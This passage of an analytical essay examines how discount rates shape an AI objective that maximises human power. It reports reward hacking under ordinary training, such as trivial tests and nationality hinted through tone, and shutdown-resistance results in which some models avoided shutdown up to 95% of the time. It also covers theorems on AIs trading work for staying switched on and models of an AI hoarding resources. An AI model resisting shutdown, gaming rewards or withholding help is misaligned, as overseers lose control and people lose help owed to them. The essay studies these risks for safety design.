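With a thousand options, she has less power than if she had no choice at all. This is an exaggeration, because in the model every wrong option tempts her equally, while real shoppers filter and sort. Still, it shows that the measure of power already accounts for overload before η is applied. Raising η because people feel overwhelmed would penalise overload twice. It would also overlook the benefit of better advice. If advice raised β from 3 to 4, the best menu would grow to about 54 options and her effective options would rise from 5.3 to 13.9.

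The case for diminishing value is strongest for people with the least power. At η = 1, going from one option to two removes half of the penalty, and all further options together can remove only the other half. Heitzig and Potham also protect a person's last bit of power in trades between people, in keeping with their appeal to minimal individual rights. No gains to k others who have one bit each can make up for taking that bit, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is seven people at ξ = 3.

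Time preference weakens this protection. At a γ_r equivalent to 1% a year, the AI would raise one person today from 1 bit to 2 for a year, even if that took away someone's last bit for a year 69 years from now.

Some power consists of having more than other people. Only one candidate can win an election and only one bidder can buy a particular house, so nobody's chances improve if everyone becomes richer and better informed. Heitzig and Potham's measure captures this as long as its model of other people's behaviour is accurate, because it counts the goals a person can attain given what others do. General progress leaves N unchanged for purely competitive goals, so there is no reason to discount. If competition cancels half of the growth in the earlier example, the discount on an option falls from 13.9% to 6.9%.

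AI systems could be among the competitors. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI doing research for people might gain more power than they do, because only the AI understands some of the results. They leave open whether this is a problem if people gain power too. It is a problem if what matters is people's share of all the power in the world, because that share could shrink even as their own options multiply. The sign of g then depends on whether the designer measures people's options or their share of power.

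### Why the growth term should not go into γ_r

The curvature already accounts for growing power, so a growth term in γ_r would count it twice. In the terms of Heal's *Discounting*, γ_r corresponds to a utility discount rate, which applies to wellbeing, and the 13.9% rate on options corresponds to a consumption discount rate, which applies to goods.

British appraisers set a precedent by discounting health benefits at a rate two percentage points below the standard one. One argument for the lower rate, Drupp and colleagues explain, is that officials count health in quality-adjusted life years, which already measure wellbeing, so they should discount those years only for pure time preference.

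The next table shows how much weight a small addition to people's options gets ten years from now, relative to the same addition today, if η = 1 and power changes by one bit over the decade. The middle row is for an AI that values all options equally and includes the 13.9% in γ_r instead.

| Where the designer puts the growth term | Power rises by a bit | Power falls by a bit |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the curvature | ¼ | 4 |
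| Only in γ_r | ¼ | ¼ |
| In both | 1/16 | 1 |

If power grows as forecast, γ_r alone gives the right weight. If power falls instead, γ_r gives a sixteenth of the right weight, because a fixed factor doesn't change with the power people actually have. If the growth term is in both places, the two effects cancel when people are losing power, and the AI does nothing extra for people who will have half as much power.

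A fixed factor also gives too little weight to people who stay behind while others gain power. Suppose most people have a thousand options in 2100, but one woman has only two. A third option would reduce her penalty by 1/6, as it would for anyone with two options today. With the 13.9% in γ_r, an AI deciding in 2026 would give her gain about 1/28,500 of the weight it would give the same gain today, because other people had become more powerful.

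## Short horizons chosen for safety or accuracy

A designer may think that people in 2200 matter as much as people alive now and still want an AI that plans only a short way ahead. The AI's forecasts get less accurate the further ahead it looks, and an AI that plans over many years may find harmful ways to raise its score that nobody notices in time. The easiest way to shorten its planning horizon is to lower γ_r, but the AI then behaves exactly as if its designer cared less about later people.

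### Forecast errors that look like impatience

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe a planner who cares equally about all dates but can only guess what later events will be worth. The planner simulates each event, and the simulation's error grows with the event's distance. A sensible planner doesn't take such a simulation at face value, but combines the simulated value s with μ, the average value of events of that kind:

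best estimate = μ + D(t) × (s − μ), with D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

Here t is the delay in years, and α is the variance that each year adds to the simulation's error, divided by the variance of the true values among events of that kind. If μ is zero, the estimate is D(t) × s, so the planner discounts distant events just as an impatient person would.

Suppose α is 0.1, so that after ten years the simulation's errors are as large as the real differences between projects. An AI can give a town's residents two extra options today, or start a project that its simulation predicts will give them five in twenty years. If projects of this kind achieve nothing on average, D(20) is one third and the AI expects only 1.7 options from the project, so it provides the two options today. With a better world model that halved α, it would expect 2.5 and start the project.

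Forecast noise pulls estimates towards the average result of past projects, which need not be zero. If similar projects had usually added one option, the AI would expect 2.3 options from this one, even with the poorer model. If they had usually removed one of people's options, a simulated gain of one option in twenty years would become an expected loss of a third of an option.

No constant γ_r can reproduce this pattern. If α is 0.1, the implied discount rate starts at 10% a year, falls to 5% after ten years and is below 1% after a hundred. An event a century away keeps 9% of its simulated value, whereas a constant rate that matched D(t) at ten years would leave it 0.1%. Gabaix and Laibson show that noise produces a constant rate only if the variance of the noise grows exponentially, an assumption they call heroic.

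The same caution can make a planner ignore a real danger. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, drivers see a distant pothole that will do 4 units of damage, while swerving is as bad as 2 units of damage. Most potholes do about 1 unit and the view is poor, so even drivers who care about the damage estimate it at 1.3 on average and keep going. An AI could underestimate a distant loss of human control in the same way if most of the changes it has learned from were harmless.

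If an AI already corrects its forecasts for noise in this way, a designer who also lowered γ_r would count the noise twice. The way to reduce the noise is to improve the forecasts, and Gabaix and Laibson stress that this kind of discounting would disappear if the planner knew the future.

### Planning with a poor world model

An AI that takes its forecasts at face value will tend to choose plans that it has overrated. If all the plans are equally good and its estimates contain random errors, the best-looking of two plans will be overrated by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of a thousand by about 3.2. Planning further ahead has a similar effect, because it gives the AI more ways to exploit mistakes in its world model.

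*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a bound that Nan Jiang and colleagues proved in 2015 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The system estimates a world model from a limited number of observations and plans in it with a lower discount factor than the one its designer uses to judge the results. The bound on the resulting loss depends on how many different strategies could be optimal under some possible world model, and this number tends to grow with the planning discount factor. The system misses real later benefits if the factor is too low, and plans around benefits that exist only in its model if the factor is too high. Intermediate factors did best, and the best factor rose as the system got more data.

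Later work refined this result. In *POMRL* (2022), reliable prior knowledge about the environment lengthened the best horizon, just as more data did. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the theory to systems that see only part of their surroundings. It also suggests using different discount factors in different situations, since only a few states may call for foresight. An AI with human power as its objective could look a century ahead before selling a town's water rights, but only a week ahead when scheduling the town's buses.

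Recent systems still have this problem. *HaM-World* (2026) kept a learned world model fixed and varied only how many steps ahead the planner looked in four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the planner's usual setting. The planner could correct itself after every real step, but an AI that has made an irreversible decision can't.

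A short horizon also discourages an AI from learning more before it acts. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information with one that plans only for reward. At γ = 0.99, the first agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher in a diagnosis task and 22 points higher in a choice between uncertain payoffs. At γ = 0.9 the advantage vanished, because the benefit came only after several observations and discounting made it too small. A designer who shortens the horizon because the AI knows too little may therefore keep it from learning more.

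In Jiang's result, the designer plans with a lower discount factor but still judges the outcome with the original, higher one. The designer of an objective for human power could likewise judge outcomes with γ_r close to 1 and plan with a lower factor until the world model improves.

### Training an AI to look one step ahead

Even with better forecasts, an AI could still competently pursue the wrong thing. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer wouldn't want, can be hard to detect when it takes many steps, because each step may look harmless. A far-sighted AI might also delay helping people while it accumulates resources.

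*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes the incentive for plans that set up a trick to earn reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. Under MONA, the system learns only from the reward for its next step, as if γ were 0. Part of that reward is an overseer's rating of how useful the step will be later. The overseer gives the rating without seeing what happens afterwards, so the system gains nothing by setting up such a trick. It can still learn to act with foresight, as long as the overseer understands and approves of each step.

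In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide on each loan from the summary. With ordinary training, it learned to hint at nationality through its tone, while the MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality. In a simple grid game, the system could block a camera and collect a reward twice, and it became more likely to do so the further ahead it planned.

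MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms the rating. When Farquhar and colleagues based the rating on the later decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the hints about nationality returned. MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step, including misleading the overseer. And it removes only an incentive that comes from training, so a system that has picked up long-term aims in some other way may still pursue them.

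Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the camera game. In the original data, a neural network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases, while one trained with MONA and perfect ratings never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. When Heath replaced the perfect ratings with ones from a learned model, the system in the best run still never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. The trials were small, with at most 3,072 training steps instead of about a million, and a system that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat.

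If a designer used MONA to protect human power, the overseers would have to rate how each step affects people's power later, and decide how much a loss in fifty years matters compared with a gain today. So even if the AI's own discount factor is 0, someone still has to choose a discount rate.

### Patience and the off switch

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves a theorem that links an AI's patience to how much it will give up to avoid being shut down. For example, an AI that discovers facts might rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If people will switch it off tomorrow unless it spends today preventing this, it can either find 50 facts today and then stop, or find none today and 101 tomorrow. It therefore gives up 50 facts to stay on, and a more patient AI would give up more.

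The theorem assumes that the AI can rank any two options, that its rankings are consistent, and that they don't depend on what else is available. It also assumes that the AI cares only about when people press the shutdown button and how well it achieves its goals at each step. If such an AI will sometimes accept less now for more later, it will also sometimes make sacrifices to prevent its shutdown, or to cause it if it prefers to be off.

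Suppose an AI with a constant discount factor γ produces the same value every day and expects people to switch it off permanently from tomorrow. It would give up at most γ/(1 − γ) days' worth of its work to prevent this.

| Discount | Most the AI would pay to stay on | Weight of human power in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a day | 1 day's work | practically none |
| 1% a day | 99 days' work | practically none |
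| 3% a year | 33 years' work | 74% |
| 1% a year | about a century's work | 90% |

The rates that economists argue about hardly matter here, because an AI that discounted the future at 3% a year would still give up a lot to avoid being shut down. If it could talk people out of pressing the shutdown button by losing half a day's work, it would do so unless its discount rate were above 67% a day. Thornley considers impatient AI promising but warns that any degree of impatience leaves an AI less useful than one would like, less safe to leave switched on than one would like, or both. The approach works only if interfering with the button always requires the AI to give up more than it is willing to.

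Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether results of this kind show a risk of catastrophe, arguing that a request to shut down is evidence that something has gone wrong and that an AI that cares about human wishes would prefer obeying the request to ignoring it. The argument targets another of Thornley's theorems, but it also bears on the one about patience, which does not allow for an AI that cares about the request itself. It is especially relevant to an AI whose objective is human power, because people's power includes the ability to switch the AI off. Heitzig and Potham argue that their objective gives an AI reason to accept correction, but that reason could be outweighed if the AI expected people to gain far more from its staying on.

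Even with γ_r set to 0, the AI wouldn't be indifferent to shutdown, because an impending shutdown immediately lowers people's chances of attaining goals with its help.

Existing systems have also resisted shutdown over very short periods. Thorstad reviews a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the figure to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Since only a few more maths problems were at stake, a discount measured in years would have made no difference.

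### What a short horizon misses

A short-sighted AI has no reason to avoid harm that builds up slowly. Suppose it can take over one more task from a town's residents each month. Each takeover gives them 5% more options for that month but permanently reduces their options by 1% from the next month on, because they lose a skill or a say in some decision. At η = 1, an AI with a γ_r below about 0.82 a month will take over another task every month. After ten years, the residents will have lost about 70% of their options.

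Overseers could stop this if they noticed it, but each month's step looks like a small improvement. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that might disempower them, which suggests that user approval alone would be a weak safeguard.

A heavy discount also makes an AI undervalue waiting to learn more before it takes an irreversible step. An AI that gives later years no weight will cut down a forest for any gain today.

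Competition makes short horizons hard to maintain. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Their example is a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and that no overseer would have approved in advance. A company whose system plans a year ahead may therefore win customers from one whose system plans a day ahead. When the measure is flawed, as in the programming experiment, part of this advantage isn't real, but customers may see only the measured results.

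Finally, people may mistake a safety setting for a moral judgement. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a social scientist who studies their patient planner's choices and wrongly concludes that the planner discounts the future at D(t). Engineers who inherit an AI with a γ_r of 0.9 could make the same mistake and keep the number long after better forecasts or better oversight have removed the reason for it. They could also copy it into a system that decides about pensions or nuclear waste. Designers can make this less likely by keeping the planning factor separate from γ_r and recording why the planning factor is low and what evidence would justify raising it.

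### Other ways to limit long-range plans

A designer could instead cut off the AI's planning at a fixed distance. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a cut-off gives full weight to everything before it and none to anything after, while a discount reduces weight gradually. At γ = 0.9 a year, the effective horizon is ten years, but 35% of the total weight lies beyond year ten. A gain in fifty years would still outweigh one today if it were about 200 times as large. A ten-year cut-off rules out such long-range bets and gives full weight to power in the ninth year, which the discount would cut by more than half.

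Its weakness is that the AI has no reason to care about what it leaves behind in year eleven. Farquhar and colleagues' version addresses this by adding an overseer's rating of the state at the end of the planning period. The AI also isn't wholly indifferent to later years, because when it plans today it takes into account what it will do next year, when it will be looking a year further ahead.

Softer maximisation makes the AI less likely to pick the top-scoring plan, without changing how much weight the future gets. In Heitzig and Potham's objective, this means lowering β_r. Suppose a plan with a hidden flaw has a total penalty of 10 and a sound plan has 11. The AI chooses the flawed plan 99% of the time at β_r = 50, but only 62% of the time at β_r = 5. If the flawed plan's penalty looked half as large as the sound plan's, however, the AI would still choose it 97% of the time at β_r = 5.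 Lowering β_r therefore helps with small errors in the score but much less with large ones, and it also makes the AI pass over good plans more often.

People can also approve long-term plans directly, which lets an AI pursue goals for 2100 as long as they understand how it will do so. For most purposes, Farquhar and colleagues favour having the overseer predict how useful each action will be. A prediction market would bring in more expertise, but traders might rate a trick highly because they foresee that it will earn a high score. Approval also leaves the decision to living people, who may favour themselves over future people.

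One method addresses the off switch specifically, without changing the discount rate. Thornley and others train systems to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that the system does its best however long it runs but doesn't try to run longer. Thorstad objects that such a system can forgo large gains. In a small grid game, pressing a button gives the system more time to collect coins, but a system trained this way presses it only half the time, however many more coins it would collect.

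The drawback could be smaller for an AI that protects human power, because people's lives continue after it shuts down. A designer could make the AI indifferent to its shutdown date and have it compare only futures that share that date. The AI would still give full weight to human power long after the shutdown. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it, but no reason to keep itself running.

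## A worked model of helping now versus investing for later

Suppose an AI can spend all its time helping a woman do whatever she wants, which gives her 5 bits of power, or 32 effective options, for as long as it runs. It could instead spend ten years building a railway. During those years it has less time for her, so she has only 3 bits, or 8 options. After that, the railway gives her 6 bits, or 64 options. To keep the arithmetic simple, both plans go on forever, and someone else takes the woman's place when she dies. All rates compound continuously, so at a total rate r, a moment t years from now has weight e^(−rt).

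### Ten lean years

Let x = e^(−10r) be the weight of a moment ten years from now. The building years then account for a share 1 − x of the total weight from now to infinity, and the later years account for the remaining x.

If value is linear in bits, the weighted average is 5 for helping and 3(1 − x) + 6x = 3 + 3x for building. Building is better if 3 + 3x is more than 5, which means x is above ⅔ and r is below ln(1.5)/10, or 4.05% a year.

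With η = 1, each moment has a penalty of one divided by the number of options: 1/32 for helping, 1/8 while the AI builds and 1/64 afterwards. Building wins if

$$\frac{1-x}{8}+\frac{x}{64}<\frac{1}{32}$$

Multiplying by 64 gives 8 − 7x < 2, so x must be above 6/7 and r below ln(7/6)/10, or 1.54% a year. The threshold is lower because curvature makes the lean years count for more. Dropping from 5 bits to 3 loses twice as many bits as rising from 5 to 6 gains, but it adds six times as much penalty as the rise removes.

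An unavoidable hazard of 1% a year lowers each threshold by one percentage point, since the railway helps only if people survive to use it. The table also includes two other ways to value power. The last column gives the year in which the gains would offset the losses if the AI didn't discount.

| Value of a moment | Building wins if the total rate is below | Highest δ with a 1% hazard | Losses made up by year |
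|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 8.47% | 7.47% | 17.5 |
| Bits | 4.05% | 3.05% | 30 |
| η = 1 | 1.54% | 0.54% | 70 |
| η = 2 | 0.49% | None | 210 |

The last column also gives the shortest planning cut-off at which an AI would build the railway. With a 50-year cut-off, an AI that adds up bits would build it, but one with η = 1 would not. For an AI that counts only the woman herself, her remaining lifetime is the cut-off. If she has 50 years to live, such an AI with η = 1 should help her now even at a zero discount rate, because too much of the railway's gain would go to whoever comes after her.

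Heitzig and Potham's AI doesn't switch abruptly at the threshold, because it is more likely to choose better plans but doesn't always choose the best one. With η = 1 and β_r = 5, it would build with probability 96% at a total rate of 0.1%, 71% at 1%, 15% at 3% and 4% at 5%. The probability is about 50% near 1.54%, so a designer who chose a rate there would leave the decision largely to chance.

Low rates also make the AI willing to bet on projects that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose the railway may turn out to be useless, in which case the woman goes back to 5 bits after the ten years. With η = 1 and ρ = 1, an AI with a rate of 1% would build only if the chance of success were above 63%. At 0.1%, it would put her through the ten lean years for a 6% chance of success. At a zero rate, any chance would be enough, because a permanent gain eventually outweighs any temporary loss. A designer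 who chooses a very low rate therefore needs good estimates of the chance of success and a reason to believe that the gains will last.

### Dividing resources between now and later

Most AI systems could do some helping now and some investing for later. Suppose an AI manages resources that earn a return R each year. It spends part of this income to give people options now and reinvests the rest. The number of options is proportional to what it spends, and their value has curvature η.

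To find the best plan, consider moving a little spending from today to a date t years ahead:

1. Each option the AI withholds today becomes e^(Rt) options by then.
2. The total rate r = δ + μ reduces the weight of each of these by the factor e^(−rt).
3. If people's options grow at the rate g in the meantime, curvature reduces the value of an extra option by a further factor of e^(−(1+η)gt).
4. On the best plan, moving spending in either direction brings no gain, so the three effects cancel and R = r + (1+η)g.
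5. Options can keep growing at g only if the resources do too. Reinvesting a share s of the income makes the resources grow at sR, so s = g/R.

Solving for s gives

$$s=\frac{R-\delta-\mu}{(1+\eta)R}$$

This is Arrow's saving formula, with the hazard added to δ and with 1+η in place of his θ.

| Total rate | R = 5%, η = 1 | R = 30%, η = 1 | R = 5%, plain sum of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% | 49.8% | 98% |
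| 1% | 40% | 48% | 80% |
| 3% | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| 5% | 0% | 42% | 0% |

If the total rate is higher than R, the reinvested share of income is negative and the AI uses up its resources. If the rate is zero, the share is 1/(1+η), whatever the return. An AI that cares equally about all dates therefore spends half its income on people's present options when η = 1, and two thirds when η = 2. Curvature limits how much the AI holds back from people today, even at a zero rate. An AI that adds up bits has no such limit and would reinvest everything at that rate.

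The discount rate matters most when returns are modest. Raising it from 0.1% to 3% lowers the reinvested share by 29 percentage points at R = 5%, but by only about 5 at R = 30%. If the right rate is 0.1% and the designer uses 3% by mistake, the total penalty, judged at the right rate, is 48% higher than necessary when resources return 5%, and less than 1% higher when they return 30%. So if AI makes investment extremely productive, designers who disagree about the discount rate should still agree on roughly how much to invest.

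The wait for the benefits also depends on the return. At a total rate of 0.1% and η = 1, people start with about half the options, or one bit less, than they would have if the AI spent its whole income on them. They catch up after about 27 years if the return is 5%, and in less than five years if it is 30%.

### What the formula assumes

The AI never leaves people with nothing under this formula because the formula assumes they depend on it for all their options. Suppose instead people have eight options of their own, and the AI's whole income could provide four more. With R = 5%, η = 1 and a total rate of 3%, the AI would give them 1.6 extra options immediately. With a total rate of 0.1%, it would reinvest everything for the first 13 years and give them nothing during that time. Curvature therefore leads the AI to help people who would otherwise have very little, but a patient AI may still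 delay help for a long time if people can manage on their own.

A constant return is another strong assumption, because land, energy and materials will run short at some point. The model in *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) keeps the return constant but caps capital. A very patient planner puts investment first until the economy reaches the cap, which takes a finite time, and then keeps consumption steady. A less patient planner lets capital and consumption decline, and an extremely impatient one stops investing altogether. With such a cap, even a patient AI would therefore eventually have no more capital to build up.

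The model also assumes that the population is constant, that the AI can't affect the hazard, and that the AI will hand over what it has accumulated. The chance that the AI loses the resources or keeps them for itself, like the chance of any other disaster that people survive, belongs in the world model rather than in μ.

### Delivery that never comes

If value is linear in the number of options, waiting can be better at every date. Suppose the return R is 5% and the total rate is 1%. Resources that could provide 100 options today could provide 105 next year, which count as much as 104 today. Waiting a century gives a weighted total of about 5,460. Waiting is then better again for the same reason, so whenever R is above the total rate, the AI has no best date to deliver and people never get anything. The formula for s also has no solution, because linear value means η = −1, which makes the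 denominator zero.

Some curvature lowers the rate the AI needs to avoid this. For η between −1 and 0, a best plan exists only if the total rate is above −ηR. For example, at η = −½ and a return of 5%, the total rate must be above 2.5%. For a plain sum of bits, any rate above zero is enough, and with a positive η the AI needs no discount. The limit also depends on the model. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans examined a simple growth model with positive, zero and negative rates and found that zero was the lowest rate at which a best plan existed.

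Economists have used the prospect of endless waiting to argue for discounting. Pavel Potužák, drawing on earlier work by Olson and Bailey, sets out the argument that compound interest over an endless future can raise consumption without limit, so someone without time preference would put off all consumption. In the model above, this holds for a plain sum of bits, but at η = 1 the AI would still spend half its income now.

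Koopmans found a version that results from population growth and called it the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. A planner who counts everyone's welfare equally can save for a period of high consumption, but keeps postponing it because more people will be there to enjoy it later. Rendall's *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness* lists this among the reasons economists give for discounting.

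*Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* avoids the need for a discount by ruling out plans in which consumption later falls. This removes the reason to save for a temporary splurge. The rule wouldn't help with an AI that values options linearly and earns a constant return, because the longer it waited, the more power it could deliver and sustain forever. A minimum level for people's present power would help more, but the AI would then hold them at that minimum while it accumulated everything else.

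Computer scientists have found the same failure in artificial agents. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, imagines an agent that can collect a single prize at any step. The prize is worth (k − 1)/k at step k, so its value grows towards 1. An agent that maximises its average reward over a finite life waits until the last step. If its life has no end, it never collects the prize.

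A planning cut-off that moves forward with the agent can be just as bad. In an example from *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), the prize is ½ if taken now, ⅔ at the next step, ¾ at the step after that, and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead always sees a larger prize one step away, so it keeps postponing and never collects. An agent with a constant discount factor eventually collects, after eight or nine steps at γ = 0.99 and about thirty at 0.999. Lattimore and Hutter add that programs for games such as chess use moving cut-offs without much trouble, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way, as investment often does.

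If there is a ceiling on resources, the AI eventually stops waiting, but perhaps not soon enough. An AI that values options linearly and can expand its resources at most a thousandfold would deliver nothing for 138 years at a return of 5%, or for 23 years at 30%.

### The dispute about hoarding

Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* started a debate over whether an AI that empowers people would ever let them use their power. One critic wrote that such an AI would ignore what he wants power for and would even oppose his using it, because using power can mean losing it. It might also try to persuade him to want power for its own sake. Another critic asked how the measure of empowerment would distinguish an AI that earns money for someone on Monday and hands it over on Tuesday from one that brainwashes them on Monday to want more power. Both leave the person with more resources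 from Tuesday on.

Cannell accepts that a long horizon favours saving over spending. His main defence is that, over a long enough horizon, gaining power is the best first step towards almost any goal. He expects a highly capable AI to find it easier to create wealth itself than to brainwash people into becoming better earners, but he concedes that it may have an incentive to change people's discount rate to match its own.

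The defence works while someone is building up resources. A couple saving for a house and a couple saving for a trip around the world may do the same things for ten years. But when they spend their savings, if an AI scores only their power, its objective gives no reason to support either choice. At a zero discount rate, the AI may also never reach the point at which saving should stop.

Cannell replies that much of what looks like spending converts one kind of power into another. For example, a tourist who pays for a submarine trip gets knowledge and a story to tell friends. But he admits that someone who eats an expensive meal alone at home does give up power for pleasure. For such cases, he suggests that the AI could learn people's near-term wants separately and use power only as a guide to the long term. Or designers could match the AI's discount rate to people's own, so that it gives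 up some later wealth for options now. He warns that if they did too much of this, power would no longer match people's long-term goals.

Learning near-term wants is the more promising reply, though it brings back part of the problem that made power attractive as an objective. Matching the rate has less effect when returns are high. At R = 30% and η = 1, even a rate of 5% leaves the AI reinvesting 42% of its income. People's own discounting is also often inconsistent, and an AI that copies it can fail in the opposite way, always planning to start investing next year and never doing so. In a simulation in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), an agent planned at every step to take a small immediate reward once more and then leave for a larger, later one, so it never left.

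Stephen Zhao objects to Cannell's idea of a cut-off between the short term and the long term. A cut-off that is too short makes the AI short-sighted, while one that is too long leads the AI to stop people from ever spending their money. A fixed number of years creates odd cases around the boundary, and he doubts that an adaptive cut-off would be easy to build. Lattimore and Hutter's example strengthens his case, because even a cut-off of a sensible length can make an agent wait forever if the cut-off moves forward with time. A fixed calendar date avoids this, but the designer would have to choose the date in advance, and the AI would ignore everything after it.

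Zhao also points to an experiment in which an AI co-pilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. When the co-pilot gave too much weight to the pilot's power, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because descending reduced what the pilot could still do. Cannell attributes this to the game's short horizon. He says a far-sighted co-pilot would land if fuel were limited and the pilot had years to live after landing. That is plausible, because landing would then give the pilot more options than it took away. But a longer horizon doesn't help with the solitary meal, since it only gives the lost savings more weight.

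### Options held and options used

The trouble arises because the objective scores a history only by how much power people have at each moment. Whether people attain the goals they actually have affects the score only through the power this leaves them with.

A similar result holds for an agent's own power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that if an agent doesn't discount and can stay where it is, no action gives it more power than staying. The agent can still do later anything it could do by moving now, while moving may close off some possibilities. With a discount, later possibilities are worth less, so staying can leave the agent with less power than moving.

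Suppose a woman's savings will buy any one of eight things, and the AI has to place the order. Her possible goals are the eight purchases and keeping the money. If the AI will order immediately, she has nine options, or 3.2 bits. Once she has bought something, only that goal remains attainable, so she has 0 bits even if the purchase was what she wanted.

Heitzig and Potham's measure does protect her against an AI that never orders, because keeping the money is then her only attainable goal, so she has 0 bits from the start. For this reason, Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to obey an irreversible command eventually, although they note that delaying it leaves the person with the power to decide for longer.

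The AI may still wait a long time before placing the order. If it can bind itself to a date, with ζ = 2, η = 1, and both γ_r and γ_h corresponding to about 1% a year, the best date for the AI is 114 years away, after the woman's death. Lowering γ_r to 0.9 a year brings the date forward to 33 years. Leaving γ_r at 0.99 and lowering γ_h to 0.9 brings it forward to 21, because a long wait then takes away more of her power in the meantime. Without a binding commitment, the AI would face the same choice again when the date came and would prefer another delay. The example is extreme, since few purchases end all other choices, but it suggests that discounting is a poor remedy for hoarding, because even a rate of 10% a year doesn't make the AI place the order within a reasonable time.

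Information about what she wants helps more. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way in which the AI estimates how likely a person is to have each goal and weights the goals by those probabilities. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that the woman wants to buy a boat and divides the other 10% equally among the remaining eight goals. Buying the boat then lowers her score by 0.15 bits instead of 3.2, and a delay of just over five years would lower it by the same amount. The AI therefore has a reason to order the boat soon, even with a γ_r close to 1. But if it is wrong about the boat, the same weights make it too willing to give up options she would have preferred to keep.

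## What published models and experiments show about the AI's horizon

Heitzig and Potham also tested their objective on small invented situations they could solve on paper. In some, the AI behaves well even if it gives the future no weight. In others, its behaviour changes greatly with γ_r.

### Behaviour that needs no patience

Heitzig and Potham compare what an AI could do when a person wants either task A or task B done and the AI doesn't know which. If the AI just does A, the person has one option, or 0 bits of power. If it labels two buttons and binds itself to obey them, a fully rational person has two options, or 1 bit. If it plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't reveal how, the person has to guess, so each goal has an even chance of being achieved, which gives −1 bit at ζ = 2. The AI therefore commits itself in advance. It would do so even with γ_r = 0, because the person gains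 the power as soon as the AI commits.

The example of the AI that asks for confirmation also works at γ_r = 0. In the 2025 paper, the best AI asks for confirmation twice before acting, but in the 2026 paper it asks only once, although both papers use an error rate of 10% and a γ_h of 0.99. The 2025 calculation discounts only the rounds that end without a confirmed order, while the 2026 calculation also discounts the final, successful round.

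| Times the AI asks back | Capability, 2025 calculation | Capability, 2026 calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.958 |

The later version is correct for this objective because the person has to wait through the successful round too. The best number of questions also depends on γ_h. At γ_h = 0.9 the AI acts on the first order, and at 0.999 it asks back twice. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI with γ_r above 0 to ask more often, because the person keeps the power to decide in the meantime, but they don't calculate how much more.

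### Giving someone the means to harm themselves

In another example from 2025, the AI can give a woman a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. She has x effective options without the pill. Having it adds a fraction v of an option, where v is close to 1 if she could reliably use the pill when she wanted to. The AI expects her to take it with probability p at each step. In a coma, she would have only one option, staying alive.

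With η = ξ = 1 and a large x, the extra option lowers her penalty by about v/x² per step. Taking the pill raises the penalty from almost 0 to 1 for every later step, and those steps have a total weight of γ_r/(1 − γ_r). Heitzig and Potham show that the AI provides the pill only if, approximately,

$$p < \frac{1-\gamma_r}{\gamma_r}\cdot\frac{v}{x^2}$$

For x = 100 and v = 1, this gives:

| γ_r | Total weight of later steps | Highest chance of use per step |
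|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 in 990,000 |

The two numbers in each row multiply to 1 in 10,000. A more patient AI is stricter only because it counts more of the years she would lose. At γ_r = 0, it would hand over the pill no matter how likely she was to take it.

Few risky things add just one option. If a car doubled a person's options from 100 to 200 but carried a risk of permanent coma, an AI discounting at 1% a year would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 20,000 a year.

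An uncomfortable consequence of the formula is that the AI accepts greater risks for people with little power. With γ_r = 0.99, it would give the pill to someone with ten options at a coma risk of about 1 in 10,000 per step, a hundred times the risk it accepts for someone with a hundred options. This is because one more option is worth much more to the person with ten, while a coma raises either person's penalty by roughly the same amount. The model also treats a considered decision to take the pill the same as an accident.

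### Buttons that pause or destroy the AI

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether the AI would leave its pause and destroy buttons working. In their model, people have y options while the AI helps them and x while it is paused or destroyed. Each working button adds an option. (The 2026 paper labels x and y as bits, but its formulas use them as numbers of options.) At each step, the AI expects people to pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q.

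Their values are 90 options without the AI and 100 with it. If p is 1%, an AI with γ_r = 0.9 leaves the destroy button working when q is below 0.9% per step. At γ_r = 0.99, q has to be below 0.08%. As with the pill, this limit on q shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − γ_r, because destruction is permanent and a more patient AI counts more of the lost help.

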